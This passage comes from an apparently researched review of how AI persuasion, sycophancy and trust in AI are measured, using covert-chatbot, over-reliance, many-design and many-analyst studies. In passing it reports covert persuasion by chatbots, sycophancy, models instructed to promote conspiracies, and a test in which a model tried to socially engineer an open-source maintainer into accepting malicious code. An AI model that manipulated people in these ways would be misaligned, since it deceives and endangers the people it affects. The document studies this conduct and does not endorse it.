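The covert and open conditions differed in several ways, most obviously in exposure. Everyone in the open condition was meant to discuss the policy, while people with the covert chatbot saw its arguments only if the subject came up. If it came up for one user in ten, and the covert arguments moved those users as much as the open conversation would have, the average effect would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average would be the same if the subject came up for everyone and the covert arguments were a tenth as persuasive as the open conversation. Under the first explanation, the risk would grow quickly if people began to discuss politics with chatbots more often.

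Conversation logs could help distinguish these cases. Researchers could identify when each user in the covert and unmodified groups first mentioned the policy, and compare only the users who did. The comparison would be fair as long as the covert chatbot never raised the subject itself, because the two groups would have had the same experience until a user first mentioned the policy.

Another difference is whether people know the chatbot's aim, but knowing it probably doesn't make them easier to persuade. Disclosing the aim made no detectable difference in the conspiracy dialogues of Costello and colleagues. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 British policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive, found that disclosing the chatbot's intent reduced persuasion. However, a chatbot that is open about its aim can stay on the subject and present all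 its evidence, whereas a covert one has to fit its arguments into an answer about something else. That constraint may explain much of the gap, even if secrecy itself helps the chatbot.

The delay before measurement could also matter, because people might have seen a covert argument weeks before the experiment ended. If they had seen all the covert arguments a month before the final measurement, and the effect had faded as fast as in the British survey experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the original effect would have been about 0.09 SD, which is still only a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

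A factorial experiment could separate these explanations by randomising whether the chatbot reveals its aim, whether it raises the subject or waits for the user to do so, and when the researchers measure attitudes. Consent limits such work, because people who know exactly what a study tests are no longer being persuaded covertly. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions, and stopped after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics those AI agents used.

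### A precise answer to a narrower question

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. This does not mean that the survey results are wrong. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect of Kalla's open conversation was about 9 points, close to the average in the large British experiments. The difficulty is that the effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have such a conversation:

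average effect = share of people who have the conversation × effect on those people

A survey experiment sets the share close to 100% and measures the effect. With tens of thousands of participants, it can measure the effect very precisely, but a larger sample provides no information about the share in everyday life.

The share of voters who reply to campaign messages can be tiny. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that several American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. If each voter who replied had moved by 10 points and the others had not moved, the average shift across everyone the campaign texted would have been 0.17 points.

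In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise argues that getting attention is harder than persuading people. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional campaign methods. The saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the low price of generating text might suggest.

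### Where open persuasion could still matter

Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on politics. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence because advertisements are not conversations, polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point polling error would hide an effect of a fraction of a point. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of which reached a large audience. That evidence is more direct, but it covers only operations that OpenAI caught, which used older models.

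The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists extremist recruitment and false identities among recent harmful uses of AI, but cautions that such cases do not show how effective the influence is. Averages over the public can also mislead, because an AI may need to persuade only one particular person. In the institute's own testing, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

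The main reply to Kalla is that people sometimes choose to talk with a persuasive AI, as when they ask a chatbot which candidate to support or question a shop's online sales assistant. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes a company's own field experiment with an AI sales agent on 100 websites. The agent raised revenue per visitor by 10% (confidence interval 5% to 15%). The company had an interest in a good result, and many visitors to a shop already want to buy something, so the finding is weak evidence about politics. It does suggest that AI can affect behaviour outside a survey when people arrive with a decision to make. The petition experiments are consistent with this, since the AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, who are also the most likely to start a conversation about it.

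Another reply is that some people get most of their information from one assistant. If the covert effect of 1 percentage point is real, an assistant that argued against the views of 10 million such users would change about 100,000 minds. Its developer, like a company that controls a feed, would already have their attention. The effect might grow over years of use, or users might notice the bias and switch to another assistant. A study of eight weeks of arguments about one policy cannot show which is more likely.

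Both replies identify real gaps in the evidence, but neither includes data on how often people seek out political conversations with AI. A direct test would offer an openly persuasive conversation to a random half of a large group, record how many accept, and later survey everyone, including those who declined. If everyone accepted, about 120 people per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 SD. If only 5% accepted, the average effect of the offer would fall to 0.018 SD, and the experiment would need about 48,000 people per group.

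## Many designs for one hypothesis, and the measurement of trust in AI

In Kalla's experiment, an openly persuasive chatbot moved political opinions about ten times as far as a covert one. A researcher who had tested only one of them might have concluded that AI is highly persuasive or that it hardly persuades anyone, depending on which one they tested. A many-design study measures how much results depend on such design choices.

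### How a many-design study works

The organisers state a hypothesis and set a few limits, such as a maximum length for each experiment. Each team then decides what participants will do and what to measure, without seeing the other teams' designs. The organisers register all the designs, recruit people from one pool, and randomly assign each person to one design and to its treatment or control group. They report every design, whatever its result, and estimate the average effect and τ.

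Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, gave 15 teams five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious associations. One was whether people who are asked directly will admit to negative automatic associations with members of stereotyped groups. Up to 13 teams wrote materials for each question, without knowing the original findings. More than 15,000 people took part. For four of the five questions, some designs gave significant effects in opposite directions. The narrowest range of estimates for any question was −0.37 to 0.26 SD.

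Chance is unlikely to explain significant results in opposite directions. If a hypothesis had no effect in any of 13 designs, such results would turn up only about 7% of the time. The teams' skill in writing materials explained almost none of the variation between designs. Other scientists' forecasts correlated with the results, so the differences were partly predictable.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) asked far more teams to each design an experiment testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, picked 50 at random, and ran the 45 for which teams delivered working software. The 18,123 participants came from one online platform, with about 400 in each design. Every experiment had to involve real money, avoid deception and take no more than 15 minutes.

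The teams interpreted the question very differently. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competition group earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. The team measured immorality by how much people exaggerated. In another design, people competed to position sliders on a screen, then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third team awarded symbolic medals for encoding words, then let participants pay a small amount to raise or lower other people's earnings.

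On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.086 SD (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Seven designs gave a significant negative effect and two a significant positive one. The two positive results are weak evidence that the true effect differs between designs, because chance alone would produce about one such result among 45 designs. The estimate of τ is stronger evidence, at 0.17 SD, about one and a half times the typical standard error of a single design. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve moral behaviour in about 30% of designs like these.

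Some of this variation may come from flawed experiments. In four designs, the competition and control groups lost participants at noticeably different rates, and this explained about 17% of the variation between designs. But the teams' ratings of one another's designs, made before data collection, did not predict the size or direction of the effects.

### One hypothesis or several

A critic could say that the 45 teams tested several hypotheses. A bonus for reporting the most solved puzzles gives people a reason to cheat, but people who compete over sliders have no more reason to keep money from a charity afterwards. If these are separate questions, the average effect is not an answer to either, and τ partly measures how loosely the organisers worded the hypothesis.

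Huber and colleagues checked this by sorting the designs by the type of moral behaviour, by whether the competition affected people's pay, and by whether their moral behaviour affected their chance of winning. Together these features explained only about 6% of the variation. The check had little statistical power, and three features describe an experiment only crudely. Still, the result suggests that splitting the hypothesis into a few obvious parts would leave most of the variation unexplained.

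Huber and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers drew equally broad conclusions from much narrower evidence. In a well-known experiment, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. The study was published as a test of whether markets erode moral values. Researchers should count the variation across all the designs that fit their claim, so a broader claim requires a wider set of designs.

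For trust in AI, the wording matters even more, because researchers use the word "trust" for several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

### What "trust in AI" can mean

Studies of trust in AI measure at least five things:

- Stated trust is how much people say they trust the system.
- Following advice is how often their final answer matches the AI's.
- Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong.
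- Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right.
- Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Anna follows all 100 answers. Carl follows 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Anna | Carl | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following advice | 100 of 100 (100%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | Neither; Anna follows more |
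| Over-reliance | 20 of 20 wrong answers (100%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | Carl |
| Under-reliance | 0 of 80 right answers (0%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | Anna |
| Appropriate reliance | 80 of 100 correct decisions (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | Carl |

Anna's and Carl's behaviour doesn't determine how much they say they trust the AI. Anna may distrust it and follow it to save time, while Carl may admire it and check it anyway. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) observed a split of this kind in *Personalized to Persuade*, where 407 people discussed a fictional flood-protection budget with an AI. People who claimed to know more about AI had less trust in the assistant's competence but relied on it more. Still, people who said they trusted the assistant more were also more likely to follow it.

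The ranking on appropriate reliance depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a better AI gets 95 of 100 answers right, and Carl still accepts 87.5% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. He makes about 87 correct decisions, while Anna, who accepts every answer, makes 95. She scores higher than he does whenever the AI's accuracy is above about 86%. A single percentage therefore makes blind acceptance look better as AI improves, even though Anna is no better at noticing errors. Reporting over-reliance and under-reliance separately avoids this problem.

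None of these measures shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Carl might have given the same five wrong answers on his own. Many researchers therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They can then count how often people with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often people with a right answer resist wrong advice. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's estimate as a share of the initial gap. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

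Chatbots make reliance harder to measure. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that the usual measures suit systems that output a single label, whereas a chatbot's answer may be partly right or a matter of opinion. If a user accepts three claims from a reply and ignores a fourth, researchers cannot score the decision simply as following or rejecting the reply.

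### What studies of reliance have measured

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance on AI with objective data. The field had no standard measure. Sixteen papers reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Ten reported how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice.

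Even "over-reliance" has no fixed meaning. Raees and Papangelis use two definitions in the same review. The first includes every case in which a person's final answer matches the AI's wrong advice. The second, used in their formula, includes only those cases in which the person began with the right answer. If Carl would have made his five mistakes without the advice, he over-relied five times by the first definition and never by the second.

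The studies also had little in common with the situations that worry regulators. In 20 of the 22 papers, the participants were laypeople or paid online workers, and about 45% of the papers used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven papers simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Sample sizes averaged 309 participants but varied widely.

These papers test a variety of designs, but without the controls of a many-design study. They also differ in participants and outcome measures, nobody randomly assigned people across the papers, and journals may have rejected studies that found no effect. So their disagreement about how to improve reliance is hard to interpret. In the review, second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, appear to help. Several kinds of explanation had no effect, and neither did showing people how uncertain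 the AI was.

Some of the successes may also depend on the choice of measure. An earlier online experiment tested three interventions on 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images, before and after advice from a language model. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

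An intervention can have this result simply by making people more suspicious of the AI. Suppose users accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a warning lowers both figures by 15 percentage points. Over-reliance falls from 60% to 45%. But if the AI is right 80 times in 100, correct decisions fall from 80 to 71, because users now reject 12 more right answers and only 3 more wrong ones. The best-known study of cognitive forcing, which Raees and Papangelis list as a success, measured over-reliance but not under-reliance.

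### Assistants that are always wrong

More recent work has moved from single pieces of advice to repeated conversations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice a bad assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments the advisor was a language model, except that some people in the third got a one-line hint instead.

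The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth and final conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, so anyone who ended up agreeing with it had changed their mind. The table shows how many participants changed their minds.

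| Experiment | Final question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (203 in conversations) | One the participant had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
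| 3 (same experiment) | One the participant had right and was sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the right answers, they followed the consistently wrong assistant less. Without this feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The result held for both kinds of final question. In experiment 3, the researchers assigned feedback at random.

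The percentages depend heavily on the design. Without feedback, people followed the always-wrong assistant 89% of the time in experiment 2 and 48% in experiment 3. The most obvious reason is the choice of final question, since participants were on average 23% confident in their answer in experiment 2 and 95% confident in experiment 3. Switching is also easier to justify when someone is only guessing. In experiments 1 and 2 the assistant's final argument was right about half the time, so only experiment 3 measured pure over-reliance in the final conversation.

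Stated trust did not match behaviour here either. In experiment 2, participants correctly rated errors as more frequent for the always-wrong assistant than for the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 out of 7), but they followed both equally often. In experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, although most of them had just followed it. A company that used a questionnaire to check whether its customers were suitably cautious could badly underestimate how often they accept errors.

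The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one university. Few real assistants are wrong every time, and users have a harder job when an assistant's record is mixed. Experiment 1 also included an assistant that was right half the time, and 80% of people followed its final advice.

### Long series of tasks

Experiments on reliance often give people dozens of similar tasks in a row, which could make them careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, list earlier studies that found over-reliance with series of 20 to 50 tasks. The researchers had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Each block of five tasks contained exactly one AI error, in random order, so they could track over-reliance as the series went on.

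Among people who did all 50 tasks in one sitting, over-reliance rose by about 13 percentage points between the first block and the last, according to the fitted trend. They also spent less and less time on each task. This is consistent with fatigue, but they may also have come to trust an AI that was usually right.

To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do five tasks at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. Over-reliance was no lower in this group, and in one analysis it was higher. But participants complained about the number of sessions, so the schedule may have been no less tiring, and 47 people in four conditions are too few to rule out a large difference. It is therefore still unclear how much a long series of tasks inflates over-reliance. The answer matters more for someone who asks a chatbot about one contract than for a radiologist,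 whose job of reading scans all day resembles the experiment.

### What to compare chatbot advice with

Researchers also disagree about the right comparison. Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* criticises a prominent study in *Science* which concluded that sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, is harmful. In the study, participants discussed a real personal conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked with the sycophantic one were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise.

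Tappin argues that this does not show that using such a chatbot does harm in everyday life, because without it people might have talked to a friend who also took their side. The study's claim that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than humans do is based on a comparison with strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. A developer deciding how agreeable to make a chatbot does need to compare two versions. But even for that purpose the study may exaggerate the effect, since in one experiment the researchers told the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable. A chatbot without that instruction would be a more informative comparison.

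The choice of comparison can also change the conclusion about accuracy. In experiments that Tappin describes, people who researched crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did no research, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. Chatbots sometimes did worse than material written by experts.

Studies of trust have the same problem. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that an AI advisor won people over in 83% of conversations and a human advisor in 65%. The human advisors were other participants arguing for an assigned side, so the result doesn't show whether patients would trust a chatbot more than a doctor. In the flood-protection experiment, most people who had accepted the experts' recommendation changed their minds after an AI argued against it. Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that people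 defer to AI over experts. But everyone in the experiment talked with an AI, and a leaflet with the same arguments might have worked just as well.

The question also has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to a decision "they would not have otherwise taken". Tappin notes that neither the law nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" refers to.

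### A many-design study of stated confidence

A many-design study could test a specific claim about reliance, such as "showing people how confident the AI is in each answer improves appropriate reliance". The claim is plausible because people could be more sceptical of the answers the AI is less confident in. It could also fail if people ignore the numbers or distrust every answer below 100%. The organisers would have to decide which parts of the design all teams share and which parts each team may choose.

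| Part of the experiment | Rule for the teams |
|---|---|
| Participants | Common: one pool, with random assignment among designs |
| Comparison | Common: the same AI answers without a confidence level |
| Quality of the confidence levels | Common: answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time |
| Outcome measure | Common: share of right answers followed minus share of wrong answers followed |
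| Subject and difficulty of the tasks | Free |
| How the AI expresses confidence | Free: a percentage, a phrase or a colour |
| Number of tasks, payment, and whether people answer before seeing the advice | Free |

The confidence levels have to be of the same quality in every team's study, because a study with misleading ones would test a different hypothesis. The organisers could run every team's questions through the same model beforehand and check its confidence against its accuracy. The model's real mistakes would then serve as the wrong advice, so nobody would have to invent any.

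On the proposed outcome measure, Anna would score 0 and Carl 62.5 points (87.5 − 25). Making people more suspicious of all advice equally would leave the score unchanged. The measure also doesn't require researchers to ask people for their own answer first, a step that might itself make people more careful. Some people would agree with the AI by coincidence, but random assignment makes this equally common with and without the confidence levels, so it cancels out on average when researchers compare the groups. The teams should report results in percentage points, because dividing by the standard deviation would make effects look larger in designs with more tasks, where each person's score is less noisy.

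Suppose 40 teams each test 400 people, individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the true effect varies across designs with a standard deviation (τ) of 4 points. Relative to the spread of scores, that is about as much variation across designs as in the competition project. The standard error of the average effect would be about 0.75 points. If one team instead tested all 16,000 participants with its own design, it would measure that design's effect with a standard error of 0.4 points. But if its result were used to estimate the average effect across designs, the uncertainty would be about 4 points, more than five times that of the 40-team project.

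The organisers could also test whether confidence levels work better when people find out afterwards which answers were right, as the experiments with always-wrong assistants suggest they might. If only half the teams gave this feedback, the difference between the two sets of designs would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, because the designs would also differ in many other ways. If every team instead gave feedback to a random half of its own participants, the standard error could fall to about 0.8 points, provided the benefit of feedback was similar across designs.

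## Many analysts working on the same data

In a many-analyst study, all the teams work with the same existing data and differ only in how they analyse it. In a many-design study, the teams vary the experiment and the organisers fix the analysis.

### How a many-analyst study works

The organisers choose a dataset and a question and recruit teams, usually through an open call. Each team decides which observations to keep, how to turn the concepts in the question into variables, which statistical model to fit, and which other variables (covariates) to adjust for. It reports an estimate and a conclusion before it learns what the others found. In some projects, the teams then comment on one another's methods and can revise their own. Finally, the organisers convert the estimates to a common unit and measure how far apart they are. They usually offer every team co-authorship regardless of its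 result, so nobody needs a significant result to get published.

All the teams use the same observations, so sampling error affects their estimates in much the same way. The estimates differ mainly because the teams analyze the data differently. Because they share this sampling error, averaging 30 teams' estimates doesn't give the precision of 30 separate studies.

### Red cards, immigration and financial markets

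Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of four European countries and the referees they had met during their careers. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found that players with darker skin were significantly more likely to receive red cards, and nine found no significant effect.

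The top of that range is misleading because the two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise. The confidence interval for 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The next highest estimate was 1.71.

The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. Their statistical expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods explained little of the spread in results. Whether a team adjusted for a player's club or league did seem to matter. The dataset recorded these only at the time of collection, although many players had probably moved since receiving their cards. The published spread remained after each team had received comments from about five others and had been free to revise its analysis.

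*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 mostly rich countries to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Slightly more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and judged that these data could not test it in 12. The teams had submitted their analysis plans before running their models, so preregistration did not prevent the disagreement.

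The organisers catalogued 107 decisions and team characteristics and tried to predict the results from them. These factors left 95% of the variation in the estimates and 82% of the variation between teams unexplained. Expertise and prior attitudes explained almost none of the variation.

Unexplained variation in results isn't necessarily arbitrary. Breznau and his co-authors also had a computer run 2,304 versions of the analysis, and 23 choices explained only about 16% of the variation in those results. Only the programmed choices could change these results, so much of the unexplained variation probably came from how the choices combined. For example, a covariate might matter only with one measure of immigration. A method that mainly adds up the separate effects of choices will miss this.

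After the organisers revealed everyone's results, the teams could change their models, but none chose to. Some results did change when the organisers found coding mistakes.

*Non-Standard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) gave 164 teams the same 720 million trade records for a European stock index future and asked them to test six hypotheses about trends in that market. The paper calls the spread between the teams' estimates the "non-standard error" and measures it by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. This range excludes extreme results, such as one team's estimate that market efficiency had grown by 74,491% a year.

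A market is efficient when nobody can predict price changes from past prices. The median team found that efficiency fell by 1.1% a year, and the interquartile range of estimates across teams, called the non-standard error, was 6.7 percentage points. A typical team's standard error was 2.5 points, equivalent to an interquartile range of about 3.4 points (1.35 × 2.5). The choice of analysis therefore added about twice as much spread as sampling error. Teams with better academic credentials agreed no more closely than others. Estimates agreed more closely when outsiders could reproduce them from the team's code and when peer reviewers rated the analysis highly.

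In this project, feedback brought the teams' estimates closer together. The non-standard error fell by 47% over four stages, in which teams received reviews, saw the five highest-rated papers, and finally could change their estimates without supplying code to support them. Unlike Breznau's teams, they had to submit results again at each stage, which may have made revision feel normal. But some of the convergence could be imitation, since showing every team the same five papers would bring the estimates together even if those papers were wrong.

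### One hundred published claims

These projects may exaggerate the problem if their organisers picked questions on which analysts were likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) drew 100 studies from a random sample of articles published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each study, making 504 reanalyses in total.

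Of the individual reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. This figure is low partly because it requires every analyst to agree. If five analysts each had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The actual share was 34%, which suggests that some claims are much more robust than others.

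Effect sizes agreed less well than the conclusions. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 SD of the original, and 57% were within 0.20 SD. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 SD compared with 0.43 SD in the original studies. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the new analysts may have favoured ones that gave smaller effects. Neither greater expertise nor larger samples was associated with closer agreement.

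The project probably understates how fragile published research is. The organisers left out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose results they had tried and failed to reproduce with the original method. The analysts had also read the original articles, which may have steered them towards similar methods, and five people are unlikely to think of every reasonable analysis.

### When teams answer different questions

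Some of the spread in these projects comes from disagreement about what the question means rather than about statistics. The football question could call for a simple comparison of dark-skinned and light-skinned players, which needs no covariates. It could also be about racial bias, in which case analysts should compare players in similar positions, since defenders may receive more red cards whatever their skin colour. Some teams instead looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and others tried unusual methods because they expected other teams to cover the usual ones.

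Two sociologists tested this explanation by reanalysing the football data with racial bias as the only question. They ran 486 regression models with different covariates and ways of coding them. The odds ratios had a median of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the original 29 teams.

This comparison overstates the effect of clarifying the question. Without the two very imprecise estimates, the standard deviation among the original teams falls from 0.45 to about 0.18 for the remaining 27. The two sociologists also chose all 486 models, so the models reflect one view of what is reasonable. A better comparison uses the ten original teams that had clearly set out to study racial bias. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10, so their variance was about a third of that among the 27 teams. The vague question may therefore explain much of the disagreement, although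 these ten teams may also have been more careful in other ways.

The remedy is to give every analyst the same estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. A full statement of the estimand names the population, the conditions to compare, the outcome and the way to summarise the difference. For the football data, it might be the odds ratio for a red card in one game between the darkest-skinned and lightest-skinned players of the same age, build and position. Analysts would still have to choose a statistical model and decide how to handle missing data, but they would no longer have to decide whether to account for position.

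Menkveld's results fit this explanation. The teams agreed more closely about trends that left little to interpret, such as clients' share of trading volume. For market efficiency, some teams compared price movements over seconds with movements over minutes, while others compared days with months. Efficiency tended to fall when measured over the short intervals, but rose in some of the measurements over long ones. Both are reasonable meanings of "efficiency", so if an organiser chose one, the teams' results would vary less because the claim would be narrower.

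Teams can agree on an estimand and still all get the wrong answer. The football data don't include the minutes each player spent on the field. If playing time differed even modestly with skin tone and affected red cards, it could account for the apparent bias, and all 486 models would be wrong. Fixing the estimand can also hide useful objections. For example, some of Breznau's teams thought the data could not test the hypothesis. Organisers could instead have each team write down its estimand before the analysis, then compare the spread of results among teams that chose the same one with the spread across all teams.

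### Multiverse analysis

The 486 football regressions are an example of multiverse analysis, in which one team runs every combination of the choices it considers reasonable. The number of models grows quickly with each added choice. Here, five choices with three options each and one with two options gave 3⁵ × 2 = 486 models.

A multiverse analysis takes little work and shows which analytic choices change the result. Adjusting for a player's club, for example, lowered the odds ratio by about 0.12. One team can also run it on confidential data. However, the team can include only the choices it thinks of, and a simple count of the results gives a standard analysis the same weight as one that hardly anybody would choose.

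Independent analysts bring ideas that the original team would have missed, and their results show how often researchers actually make each choice. But these projects take a lot of labor. Menkveld and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 27 years of work, although researchers have begun to give similar tasks to AI agents. Independent analysts also decide how much to report, which can make their results harder to compare. Breznau's teams submitted an average of 17.5 models each, and Holzmeister and colleagues left the project out of their comparison of the three kinds of heterogeneity because it was unclear which estimate should represent each team.

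### Choices in an AI persuasion experiment

Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot or to have a neutral conversation. Everyone rates the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. This experiment would be simpler to analyze than the football data, but analysts would still have several choices to make.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| People who leave before the final rating | Ignore them; assume that their opinion did not change; calculate the largest and smallest effects that their missing answers allow |
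| Failed or very short conversations | Keep everyone; exclude these people; estimate the effect on people who had a full conversation |
| Prior attitude | Ignore the first rating; compare changes in ratings; adjust the final rating for the first |
| Outcome scale | Points; SD units; share of people who agree with the policy |
| Several issues or AI models | Weight every participant equally; weight every issue or model equally; analyse each one separately |

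Some of these options give different numbers because they measure different effects. Suppose a fifth of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot barely talk with it and don't change their minds, while the rest move by 10 points. The average effect of being assigned to the chatbot is then 8 points. A government would want this number if it expected the same share of people to lose interest. The effect on those who had a full conversation is 10 points, which an analyst can calculate by dividing 8 by 0.8, provided that barely talking with the chatbot has no effect.

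Excluding the short conversations can produce a third number. If the people who gave up were 5 points less favourable to the policy from the start than those who remained, those who remained would be 1 point more favourable than the control group before the chatbot had written anything. Comparing their final ratings with those of the whole control group would give 11 points. That number is wrong because it includes the initial 1-point difference, while 8 and 10 are correct answers to different questions.

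Analysts can appear to disagree only because they standardize the same effect differently. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 6 points is 0.24 SD. An analyst who instead divides by the 15-point standard deviation that remains after adjusting for the first rating will report 0.40 SD. Under the 0.05 SD rule that Aczel and colleagues used, these would count as different results.

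Pooling results across models can hide differences between them. When Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories, belief rose with three of them and fell with GPT-5.2. The simple average, a rise of 11.5 points, describes none of the four. An analyst who kept only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions would get a much higher figure.

### What randomisation settles

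Random assignment makes the choice of covariates much less important. In observational data, adding a covariate can change the result no matter how large the sample is. But in the chatbot experiment, people's age, party and first rating are related to their treatment only by chance, so adjusting for any of them should leave the estimate roughly the same.

With 1,000 people in each group and a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, adjusting for the first rating reduces the standard error from 1.1 points to 0.7. An analyst who adjusts and one who doesn't would both get unbiased estimates, but the estimates would typically differ by about 0.9 points, because one group will happen to start out slightly more favourable to the policy. With four times as many people, the typical difference would halve.

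The 100 reanalysed claims are consistent with this reasoning. All analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental studies, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments may also have had simpler data or clearer questions.

Even in a randomised study, the comparison can be biased if people leave after learning which conversation they are in. Suppose 5% of each group leaves for unrelated reasons, and the persuasive chatbot also drives away another 5% of its group, all of them opponents of the policy whose ratings would have been 30 points below average. Their absence raises the average rating of those who remain by about 1.7 points, even if the chatbot persuaded nobody. Adjusting for the first rating would remove much of this error, because most opponents would have given low ratings at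 the start. Adjustment would not help if the chatbot drove away people whose first ratings were ordinary but who were turning against the policy during the conversation. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Analysts also have many choices to make when they compare subgroups. To find out whether AI persuades trusting people more, they must decide which questions measure trust, whether to split people into groups and, if so, what cutoff to use. Each subgroup is smaller than the whole sample, so chance differences are larger and easier to mistake for real effects. The conspiracy dialogues worked better on women than on men in one experiment, but not in three others.

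Claims about mechanism are the least settled. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, but they randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. People who ask more questions may receive more claims and also be easier to persuade. One analyst might compare only conversations that used the same prompt. Another might adjust for the length of the conversation, which could remove part of the effect of interest, because more claims take more words. A third might count only accurate claims. The question is observational even though the data come from a randomised experiment, and analysts' answers could vary as much as they did in the red-card study.

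Independent analysts would therefore be more useful for studying how AI persuades than for estimating its average effect, which the original team could check with a multiverse analysis. But they would need the conversations to count the claims again, and the UK AI Security Institute keeps most of its transcripts private. The institute could run outside teams' code on the transcripts, check that the output contained no personal data, and return only the estimates.

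## Experiments with many teams on human oversight of AI

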